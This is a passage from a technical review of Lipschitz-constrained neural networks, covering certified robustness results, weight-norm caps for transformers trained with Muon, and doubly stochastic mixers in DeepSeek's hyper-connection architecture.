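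Hu and colleagues prove that, with circular padding, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore moves information between pixels by shifting a fraction of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and it mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. When it does this to half of them, it is equivalent to MaxMin with one rotation before it and another after it.

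The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier designs. BRONet (2025) uses orthogonal layers built from reflections, and LiResNet (2023) is a residual network that estimates its layer norms by power iteration. The certified accuracies are for radius 36/255 except in the last two rows.

| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
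| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
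| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Size accounts for much of the improvement. At similar sizes on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certified only 0.6 points more than BRONet at this radius, though 3.4 points more at 108/255. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter model is more than twenty times as large as BRONet. BRONet also reached 40.7% when trained with extra generated images, almost the same as LipNeXt without them. The new design lets models scale to larger sizes. A LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

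Larger models also need more data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on the CIFAR datasets, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell until they added generated images. Adding data has diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound is 1 at every depth, so the bound can't be used to choose the number of layers. Hu and colleagues instead compared depths by training models with a billion parameters on 400 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at radius 1 was 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128.

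### Searching for architectures with a low estimate

Another approach leaves the layers unconstrained and searches for an architecture with a low estimated constant. RACL, from *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020), does this with adjustable parameters that determine which candidate operations the network uses. It treats these parameters as log-normal random variables, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. It approximates the Lipschitz constant of the whole network by another log-normal variable, whose mean and variance depend on those parameters. The search can therefore limit the probability that the constant exceeds a threshold.

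The resulting networks resisted attacks better than those from other search methods. This is some evidence for the criterion, but a search that lowers the estimate also changes the network's operations, which could have improved robustness for other reasons. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a rival method, AdvRush, which found robust architectures by favouring those whose loss changes smoothly around each input.

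A lower Lipschitz estimate alone does not show that a network is more robust. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten also divides its Lipschitz constant and the gaps between scores by ten, so every certified radius stays the same. In the layer comparison, all the networks had a bound of 1, yet the best certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet ranged from 17.2% to 21.9% depending on the layer. A designer choosing between architectures with equal bounds has to train them and compare their certified radii.

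### The dispute over accuracy

Béthune and colleagues argue in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that requiring a network to be nonexpansive does not limit which classifications it can make, contrary to the common objection that nonexpansive networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. Any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant L becomes nonexpansive when its scores are divided by L, and the division does not change which score is highest. Lyapunov functions, which are used in control engineering to prove that a system is stable, can also be rescaled, since any positive multiple of a valid one is valid. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) rely on this when they train networks as Lyapunov functions in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

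Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to the settings of the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, divides the scores by a temperature, t, before applying softmax. With two classes, an image whose correct class outscores the other by m influences training in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(m/t)). Suppose one image is classified correctly by a margin of 0.1 and another is misclassified by the same margin. At t = 1 their weights are 0.475 and 0.525, so widening the correct margin influences training almost as much as fixing the mistake. At t = 0.01 the weights are 0.00005 and 0.99995, so nearly all the influence comes from the mistake. An ordinary network can avoid the problem at t = 1 by enlarging its scores, which a nonexpansive network cannot do.

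Prach and Lampert varied the temperature and the margin in a small AOL network on CIFAR-10. The margin is an amount subtracted from the correct class's score during training, so that this score has to exceed the others by more. The first column gives the radius that corresponds to each margin.

| Radius asked for | Temperature | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
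|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

These two settings alone changed accuracy by 32 points, with the layers and the bound unchanged. At the most accurate setting, the network came within 4 points of an unconstrained convolutional network, which reached 83.4%. But it certified almost nothing at the larger radii, so there is still a trade-off between accuracy and large certified radii, even if the constraint itself reduces accuracy only slightly. The most demanding setting, in the last row, did worse than the one above it in every column.

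The reply is less complete for harder datasets. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's 2-billion-parameter model reached 57.0% accuracy when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1, so the training target matters there too. Ordinary networks have exceeded 80% for years. A network that can represent an accurate classifier won't necessarily learn it, and *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalizing from it. According to the technical appendix, their training loss falls only logarithmically with the number of epochs.

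## Choosing transformer designs by their bounds

Designers cannot compare standard transformers by their Lipschitz bounds, because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz bound. Researchers have therefore either measured sensitivity in another way or replaced parts of the transformer to obtain a finite bound.

### Catformer and LipsFormer

Davis, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Catformer*, measured sensitivity to the weights instead of the inputs. Their measure is the average change in the variance of activation and gradient norms when random noise perturbs the weights. Because it is an average, it gives no worst-case guarantee. They proved that a transformer is less sensitive by this measure if it concatenates outputs instead of adding them through residual connections. On DMLab30, a set of reinforcement learning tasks, their network beat the best earlier design built for stability by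 13%.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, built an image transformer entirely from Lipschitz parts. They replaced LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they used the scaled cosine similarity attention described earlier. They multiplied each residual branch by a small trained weight α and initialized each weight matrix in the convolutions and dense layers with spectral norm 1. If α is 1/N for N branches and the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch is κ, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ at the start of training, but nothing enforces that bound afterwards.

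The smallest LipsFormer reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 82.7% for the transformer it was based on. It also trained without warmup, the usual practice of starting with very small steps. In shorter runs, also without warmup, the full design reached 81.6%. Putting LayerNorm back prevented convergence, and using either dot-product attention or an initial α of 0.4 made the loss diverge. Initial α values from 0.1 to 0.3 all worked. Starting the matrices at norm 1 made no difference compared with a common initialization.

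These runs are stronger evidence for the choice of parts than for the bound. With 128 tokens, weight norms of 1, a score multiplier of 12 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the attention bound in LipsFormer's theorem is about 4 × 10⁸, and e raised to that power has about 170 million digits.

### A transformer with a finite bound throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues enforced limits on the weights after every update. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Their modified architecture has 12 attention blocks and 12 dense blocks, so they gave each of the 24 branches a weight of 1/24.

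| Usual component | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x + F(x) | (23/24)x + (1/24)F(x) | If F has constant 1, so does the layer |
| Scores divided by √d | Scores divided by d, output divided by 3 | The block has constant 1 if its weight norms and input size are at most 1 |
| Squared ReLU | GELU divided by 1.1289 | The constant is 1 for all inputs |
| RMSNorm and query-key normalization | Nothing | Both are very sensitive near zero |

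The division by 3 is necessary because a change in the input alters the queries, keys and values together, and the attention bound adds the three effects. Newhouse and colleagues also removed the tanh that had limited the final scores. They capped each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input, at a root mean square (RMS) of 1.

Without normalization, nothing resets the size of the activations between blocks. The method therefore controls their size through the weights, by capping the RMS-to-RMS norm of all the other matrices.

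### Ways to cap a weight matrix

Newhouse and colleagues developed the spectral soft cap as a gentler alternative to spectral normalization. It mainly reduces the large singular values, by replacing each singular value s with s − αs³ and then replacing the result t with t + αt³. At α = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 1 to 0.973, but one of 0.2 only to 0.19999. The calculation needs only matrix products such as WWᵀW, so it avoids a slow singular value decomposition. At each step, the method uses the smallest α that cancels the largest growth the update could have caused.

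A spectral hard cap approximates exact clipping more closely, but its fixed approximation error can accumulate when the learning rate falls towards zero. The spectral hammer resets only the largest singular value. Several singular values can exceed the cap in one update, so the hammer doesn't guarantee that they all stay within it.

The soft cap's guarantee requires a known limit on the size of each update. Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, provides one. It sets all nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to approximately 1, then multiplies the matrix by the learning rate η, so the update has a spectral norm of approximately η. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each entry separately and does not control the spectral norm. A 1000 × 1000 update whose entries all have size η can have a spectral norm of 1,000η.

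### Why weight decay limits the norm under Muon

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, where λ sets its strength. If the update has norm at most η, then

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − λη)‖W‖ + η.

When ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, the right side is at most (1/λ − η) + η = 1/λ, so the norm never rises above 1/λ. If the norm starts higher, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − λη. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the limit is 10 and the excess halves within about 350 steps. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, a 2025 analysis, extends the argument to any update with a bounded norm.

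Muon's approximation can overshoot. The version Newhouse and colleagues used can raise a singular value of the update to 1.145, which would raise the limit to 1.145/λ. They allowed for this when setting the soft cap.

"Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants" compares optimizers and methods of limiting weight norms in about 2,400 small training runs. Muon gave lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, both for dense image classifiers and for small transformers. Two of the image classifiers had the same accuracy, 45%, but the bound was 7,619 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay and 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and a soft cap on the singular values of its weight matrices. The classifier trained with Muon also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

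### From weight norms to a bound

The algorithm measures a change by its largest RMS over the tokens. Suppose every matrix has norm w, and let X be the largest possible RMS of a token entering a block.

It first bounds the activations. The embeddings have X = 1. Attention averages the values, so its output is at most w²X/3 after the division by 3. The residual rule then multiplies X by at most

23/24 + w²/72.

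A dense block multiplies X by at most 23/24 + w²/(24 × 1.1289), because GELU never increases the size of its input.

The second stage bounds each block's Lipschitz constant. For a dense block, this is w². (The published formula divides it by 1.1289 again, although the rescaled GELU already has constant 1, but the effect is negligible.) In an attention block, the queries, keys and values have size at most wX, so the attention function has a bound of max(1, w²X²). The matrices before and after it contribute another w². When wX is at least 1, the whole block therefore has the bound

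w⁴X².

The last stage applies the residual rule from input to output. If L is the bound so far, it becomes (23/24)L + (1/24)L·L_block.

At w = 1, X never exceeds 1 and every layer has a bound of 1, so the stack is nonexpansive at any depth. The final scores can still have a larger bound, because the model multiplies them by a fixed scale.

### Results at 145 million parameters

The table gives the results on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly in unseen text, and the last column shows the largest activation entry in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

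| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Cap 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Cap 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Cap 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
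| Cap 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Cap 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| No cap | None | 0.7 billion | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.047, which corresponds to choosing evenly among about 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. One likely reason for the higher loss is that attention with unit-sized queries and keys can barely favour one token over another. Matching the baseline required a cap of 16, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as many training tokens.

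The bound of 10¹³⁰ for LipsFormer is probably too low. Newhouse and colleagues entered 128, the length of a query, where the original theorem uses the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the formula would give a bound about 10²² times higher.

A much smaller transformer had a useful bound. It had three attention blocks and three dense blocks, and was trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. Its bound was below 2, with an accuracy of 60% and a loss of 1.29. A published baseline with twice the depth had a loss of 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that its settings may be poor. Their best model had a loss of 1.20 and a bound of about 6. To reach these losses, they had to give each residual layer half the learning rate of the next, and they do not know why this was necessary.

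### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

With w = 16 in the recursion, one attention block and one dense block together multiply the activation bound X by 4.51 × 10.41, or about 47. The twelfth attention block can therefore receive activations of size 47¹¹, about 10¹⁸, and its bound contains the square of that number.

| Source | Contribution to the product |
|---|---|
| Squared activation bounds in attention | 10²²¹ |
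| Weight norms in attention, w⁴/24 per block | 10⁴¹ |
| Dense blocks | 10¹² |
| Total | 10²⁷⁴ |

The total is close to the published 10²⁶⁴. For a cap of 8, the same calculation gives 10¹³⁷, and the published value with spectral normalization is 10¹³⁴. Small differences are expected because the trained matrices were not all exactly at the cap.

The bound is so large mostly because it covers a worst case in which every block enlarges the activations as much as its weights allow. The recursion permits activations of about 10²⁰ at the end of the network, but none in the measured batch exceeded 160. Using 160 for X at every attention block lowers the bound to about 10¹⁰⁶, but only for those inputs. Even if every attention input had an RMS of 1, the bound would be about 10⁵³, because the weight norms multiply across 24 layers.

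The softmax step may account for little of the remaining slack. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) reports near-maximal softmax sensitivity in at least half of the sampled attention rows, at every layer and checkpoint examined.

### An empty guarantee and a useful limit

The Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee about the output. The activation bound already limits the distance between two final states to about 10²⁰. The Lipschitz bound is tighter only for inputs less than about 10⁻²⁴⁰ apart, a difference too small for 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

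The weight caps behind the bound nevertheless kept training stable. The capped models trained without any of the usual stability measures, while the uncapped model, with the same convex residuals, attention scaling and lack of normalization, diverged. The baseline, which used normalization instead of caps, also trained stably and needed a quarter as many tokens.

The drop in the largest activation, from 148,480 to 160, is harder to attribute because the baseline used squared ReLU and the capped model did not. Squared ReLU turns an input of 385 into about 148,000. Among the capped models, the largest activation also didn't rise with the bound. It was 292 at a bound of 10¹¹⁰ and 160 at 10²⁶⁴.

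Newhouse and colleagues also did not use the bound to choose the design. They found no principled way to set the weight cap, the attention scale or the final score scale, and relied on training runs to compare settings. For a designer, the evidence favours limiting the norms over ranking models by the product.

### Predicting which blocks will fail

The squared activation bound suggests a simpler test, based only on how fast each block's output and Jacobian can grow with the size of its input. Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, describe a residual branch by a growth exponent and a sensitivity exponent. If the weights are bounded and the inputs have size at most R, the output grows at most as R raised to the growth exponent, and the Jacobian norm at most as R raised to the sensitivity exponent.

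| Branch | Growth exponent | Sensitivity exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Any standard branch after LayerNorm or RMSNorm | 0 | 0 |
| Dense, with ReLU or GELU | 1 | 0 |
| Attention | 1 | 2 |
| Attention with normalized inputs to queries and keys | 1 | 1 |
| Gated dense, which multiplies two linear outputs | 2 | 1 |

With a growth exponent of 1, the logarithm of the largest possible state rises in proportion to depth. Attention's Jacobian can grow as the square of that state, so its logarithm rises in proportion to depth too. The sum of these logarithms over all layers is proportional to the square of the depth. If the weight on each branch stays fixed, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the logarithm of the bound.

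A growth exponent of 2 is far worse, because each layer can square the size of its input. If every layer did so, a state of size 10 would pass 10³⁸, roughly the limit of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, after six layers.

Gu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without normalization, and all five runs diverged. Around step 6,750, the attention scores rose sharply while the activations were still about as large as in the stable models. Normalizing only the input to the queries and keys, which lowers the sensitivity exponent from 2 to 1, prevented divergence in all five runs. Ordinary LayerNorm was also stable and predicted text better than either alternative.

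They also tested a small version of Toto 2.0, a time-series transformer with gated dense blocks. Every variant with a growth exponent of 2 diverged, and reducing attention's sensitivity only delayed the divergence. Every variant with an exponent of at most 1 finished training. The two with an exponent of exactly 1 had forecasting errors 1.0% to 1.8% lower than the fully normalized model's.

The exponents alone do not determine whether training blows up. PatchTST, a forecasting transformer, has the same exponents as the unnormalized GPT-2, yet none of its unnormalized runs blew up. It had at most 8 residual updates, compared with 24 in GPT-2. The formal certificate is also conservative. If each update can at most double the state, the leading-order formula certifies about 11 updates with ordinary attention and 16 with normalized query and key inputs, but the GPT-2 model that trained successfully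 had more than either.

This theory helps to explain why weight caps can work. The capped transformer of Newhouse and colleagues has the same exponents as the GPT-2 that diverged, but its caps limit the constants that multiply the powers of R. Normalizing the query and key inputs, by contrast, changes an exponent.

### Norm limits in larger models

*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests norm limits on models more than ten times as large. Its optimizer rescales each hidden weight matrix at every step to a fixed spectral norm of c√(d_out/d_in), so the matrix's RMS-to-RMS norm is c. It also uses updates that leave this norm unchanged to first order. A moderate value such as c = 2 gave the lowest loss.

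On a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the method reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps, and Muon with weight decay reached it in 12% fewer. Some activation measures grew about 100 times as large under AdamW as under the two spectral methods. Fixed norms also gave the lowest loss in an 8-billion-parameter model that routes tokens among specialised subnetworks. In a 200-layer model, AdamW's loss spiked often, while the fixed-norm run was the most stable.

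Most of the gain over Muon may come from the fixed norm itself. A simpler variant rescales the matrices without choosing a norm-preserving update. It averaged 56.2% on eight language benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the full method, 55.3% for Muon and 54.8% for AdamW. Each step took 1% longer than Muon with the simpler variant and 11% longer with the full method.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept both RMSNorm and query-key normalization, so these runs do not show that norm limits can replace normalization at scale. Xie and colleagues give no Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and found that the residual path remained the main source of extreme activations. Their best norm of 2 is not directly comparable with the cap of 16, because Newhouse and colleagues multiplied each branch by 1/24.

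Other optimizers can enforce a norm limit if their updates are bounded. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) proposes clipping the singular values of each update and combining this with weight decay, which again bounds the spectral norm of the weights. In tests on language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models had smaller weight norms.

### What a transformer with a small bound can represent

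The poor accuracy at a bound of 10 could mean that no transformer with a small bound can model language well, or that this design and training method failed to find one. The approximation theorem of Furuya and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is relevant to the first possibility. It shows that the gradient-step transformers described earlier can approximate, on a bounded region, any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 in the query and a fixed finite constant in the context.

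The proof adapts a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. In its basic form, this version requires a family of functions that contains the maximum and minimum of any two members. For any two inputs and any pair of output values the Lipschitz limit allows, the family must also contain a function that produces those values. Such a family can approximate every function within the limit.

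The theorem holds for any number of tokens because it treats the context as a distribution and measures changes by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into another. This restricts the functions it covers, because moving one token among n by a distance δ changes the distribution by at most δ/n, and so changes the output of a function with Lipschitz constant C in the context by at most Cδ/n. A task whose answer depends on one word in a long text therefore needs a C that grows with the length of the text.

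Within those limits, a small Lipschitz constant in the query does not prevent accurate approximation. But the theorem does not establish how large the network must be or whether training would find suitable weights. It also covers a different attention layer from the one Newhouse and colleagues trained, so it does not show how much of their model's lost accuracy a better design could recover.

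## Networks with several residual streams

In an ordinary residual network, the skip path copies a single state from layer to layer. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace this state with several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer mixes the streams with a learned matrix instead of copying them, so the skip path's Lipschitz constant can exceed 1 and compound with depth.

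### How hyper-connections work

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the streams, each as wide as the state of an ordinary network. All of them start as copies of the same input. A layer with an attention or dense block F computes

new xᵢ = Hᵢ₁x₁ + … + Hᵢₙxₙ + wᵢF(r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ).

The read weights r combine the streams into one input for the block, and the write weights w distribute the block's output among the streams. The n × n matrix H, called the mixer below, acts on the skip path. The network computes H, r and w partly from its current state, so they differ between tokens. The block still processes one input of the usual width, so the extra streams add little arithmetic, but they increase memory traffic.

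Over many layers, the skip path multiplies the streams by the product of all the mixers. Each block's output also passes through every later mixer. The product therefore controls how large an early signal is by the end of the network, and its transpose does the same for the gradient on the backward pass. If the mixers are unconstrained, the product can grow with depth.

### A loss surge at 27 billion parameters

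Xie, Wei and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek (*mHC*, 2025) observed such growth in a 27-billion-parameter language model with hyper-connections. The model's loss and gradient norm surged near step 12,000. They measured the gain of the product of the mixers, using the largest row sum of absolute values for the forward signal and the largest column sum of absolute values for the gradient. The gain peaked near 3,000. For a 4 × 4 matrix, a row or column sum of 3,000 means a spectral norm of at least 1,500.

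This is the norm of the mixers' product, so unlike the product of the layers' norms, it accounts for cancellation between mixers. The growth along the linear path was therefore not an artefact of a loose bound. The evidence that this growth caused the surge is less direct. Both occurred in the same model, and constraining the mixers removed both.

### Doubly stochastic mixers

The remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every mixer doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row and column sums to 1.

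Such a matrix has spectral norm exactly 1. Each entry of Hv is a weighted average of the entries of v, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares:

(Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ)² ≤ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ².

Adding these inequalities over all rows i gives ‖Hv‖² on the left. On the right, the coefficient of each vⱼ² is the sum of column j, which is 1, so the total is ‖v‖². The norm of H is therefore at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because H leaves the vector of all ones unchanged.

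The product of two doubly stochastic matrices A and B is doubly stochastic. Its entries are nonnegative because they are sums of products of nonnegative numbers. Let **1** be the vector of all ones. Then AB**1** = A**1** = **1**, so each row of AB adds up to 1, and the same argument with the transposes shows that each column does too. Repeating this argument shows that the product of any number of mixers is doubly stochastic, so its spectral norm is 1.

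To build such a mixer, mHC takes the exponential of every entry of an unconstrained matrix, which makes the entries positive. Sinkhorn iteration then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. Starting from the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), one round gives (0.615, 0.385) and (0.286, 0.714). Each row now sums to 1, but the column sums are off by 0.099. A second round reduces this error to 0.011, and the limit has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). DeepSeek used 20 rounds.

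### Results at 27 billion parameters

With these mixers, the largest gain fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. It stayed above 1 because 20 rounds of normalization leave small errors in the column sums, and an average error of 0.8% per layer is enough to produce a factor of 1.6 over 60 layers. Each round normalizes the rows last, so the row sums are exact and only the gradient's gain departs from 1. A matrix with row sums of 1 and column sums of at most 1.6 has a spectral norm of at most √1.6, about 1.26.

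The final training loss was 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual network. DeepSeek wrote specialised GPU code and recomputed some intermediate values instead of storing them. With these changes, training with four streams took 6.7% longer. The table gives benchmark scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
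| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The unconstrained model beat the ordinary one on every benchmark despite its loss surge, by 3.6 points on average. The constraint added another 0.9 points. A gain of 3,000 therefore indicated unstable training but did not ruin the model.

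### The blocks remain unbounded

The constraint covers only the linear path. In mHC, the read weights lie between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2, so with four streams the read and write vectors can have lengths of almost 2 and 4. If the block has Lipschitz constant L, the bound for the whole layer can approach 1 + 8L, compared with 1 + L for an ordinary residual layer. This bound also treats the weights as fixed, although they change with the input. A product bound for the whole network is therefore no smaller than for an ordinary residual network, and it is infinite if any block has no finite Lipschitz constant.

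The blocks can still make training unstable in models with mHC. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such language models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their training had loss spikes, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, where a router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Two changes kept training stable. One limited the two factors that each subnetwork multiplies together, so that no product could exceed 100. The other, applied only after a spike, used slightly older parameters to choose the subnetworks.

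### How mixing erases differences

A mixer with spectral norm 1 cannot amplify the streams, but it can shrink them. Suppose a mixer turns two streams a and b into 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b. Their sum is still a + b, but their difference is now 0.8(a − b). After 20 such layers, the difference is 0.8²⁰ of its original size, or about 1%. The product of the mixers still has spectral norm 1 because it preserves the mean of the streams.

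*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026) extends this calculation to any number of streams. The mean of the streams behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network. Each mixer multiplies the differences between streams by at most its second-largest singular value, σ₂, so the differences last for roughly 1/(1 − σ₂) layers. In the example, σ₂ is 0.8, so they last for roughly five layers. If m is the smallest entry of an n × n mixer, σ₂ is at most 1 − nm. With four streams and m = 0.02, at most about 8% of a difference remains after 30 layers.

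Permutation matrices, which reorder the streams, are the only doubly stochastic matrices that preserve the distance between any two inputs. A matrix that preserves all distances has orthogonal rows. When no entry is negative, two orthogonal rows cannot both have a positive entry in the same column, so each column has a single nonzero entry.

Li and colleagues see this fading in DeepSeek's plots of the 27-billion-parameter model. Single mixers had many entries between 0.05 and 0.5, but in products of 30 or more mixers every entry lay between about 0.17 and 0.35, close to the uniform value of 1/4. Early signals therefore reached late layers mainly through the mean of the streams. The streams can still differ, because each block writes a different amount to each one.

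### More accurate projections

The value of σ₂ also determines how fast Sinkhorn iteration converges. Near the limit, each round multiplies the error by about σ₂². In the earlier 2 × 2 example, σ₂ is 1/3, so the second round reduced the error ninefold. Mixers that preserve differences for longer have σ₂ close to 1, so the iteration converges slowly. In tests by Li and colleagues, reaching a column error of 0.001 took 13 rounds for a memory of five layers, but 81 rounds for a memory of 50.

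Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, replace the iteration for 4 × 4 matrices with Newton's method on three unknowns. They measured the total error in the eight row and column sums on 10,000 random matrices. When the entries before the exponential had a standard deviation of 10, 20 rounds in a version of DeepSeek's code left an average error of 0.051, compared with 0.0016 for Newton's method. On the largest batch, Newton's method was 28 times faster for the forward and backward passes together. They tested only the projection and did not measure whether the extra accuracy improves training.

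Other designs build exactly doubly stochastic matrices without iteration. Yang and Gao's mHC-lite takes a weighted average of all n! permutation matrices, which is practical for four streams (24 matrices) but not for many more streams. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) needs only (n − 1)² parameters, and *go-mHC* (2026) uses another direct formula. These methods remove the drift in the gain, but they still shrink differences between streams.

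### Trained mixers often barely mix

Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters and found little mixing, rather than over-mixing. With mHC and two of its exact variants, the mixers stayed close to the identity matrix, and the largest entry in a typical row was between 0.9 and 1. They suggest that the network avoids mixing because it would erase differences.

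Another possible explanation is initialisation. *cmHC* (2026) reports that mHC-lite mixers initialised near a different permutation stayed near it. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient for the mixer's parameters vanishes near every permutation, whether or not it is a good choice. Optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale small gradients, can partly compensate for this.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that the mixers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model with 43 layers, were active mainly in the first 22 layers and close to the identity afterwards. Replacing the late mixers with the identity raised perplexity by 1.9%, whereas replacing the early ones raised it by 41%. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain the model, so the 41% measures how much the finished model relies on early mixing, not how well a model trained without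 it would perform.

The streams in this model also remained distinct. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between two streams was 0.40, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This is compatible with nearly uniform products of mixers. Late mixers close to the identity cannot restore differences between streams that the early mixers have averaged out, but the blocks keep adding new ones.

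### Forcing the streams to mix

*cmHC* tests over-mixing directly by replacing each mixer H with

cH + (1 − c)J,

where J replaces every stream with the mean of all of them. Differences then shrink by at least a factor of c per layer. Over 48 layers, c = 0.96 leaves at most 14% of a difference, and c = 0.6 leaves practically nothing. The table gives the validation loss on web text for three small language models, averaged over three runs. Lower is better, and the deeper models also have more parameters.

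| Design | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | 3.564 | 3.336 | 3.244 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 3.474 | 3.259 | 3.191 |
| Unconstrained hyper-connections | 3.480 | 3.268 | 3.236 |
| mHC | 3.478 | 3.256 | 3.192 |
| c = 0.6 in all layers | 3.476 | 3.262 | 3.217 |
| c = 0.96 in all layers | 3.471 | 3.254 | 3.203 |
| c = 0.96 in the first two layers | 3.469 | 3.254 | 3.190 |

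These runs confirm that too much mixing is harmful and that the harm grows with depth. Strong mixing made almost no difference at 12 layers but raised the loss by 0.025 relative to mHC at 48 layers. Mild mixing in every layer helped slightly in the two shallower models and hurt in the deepest one.

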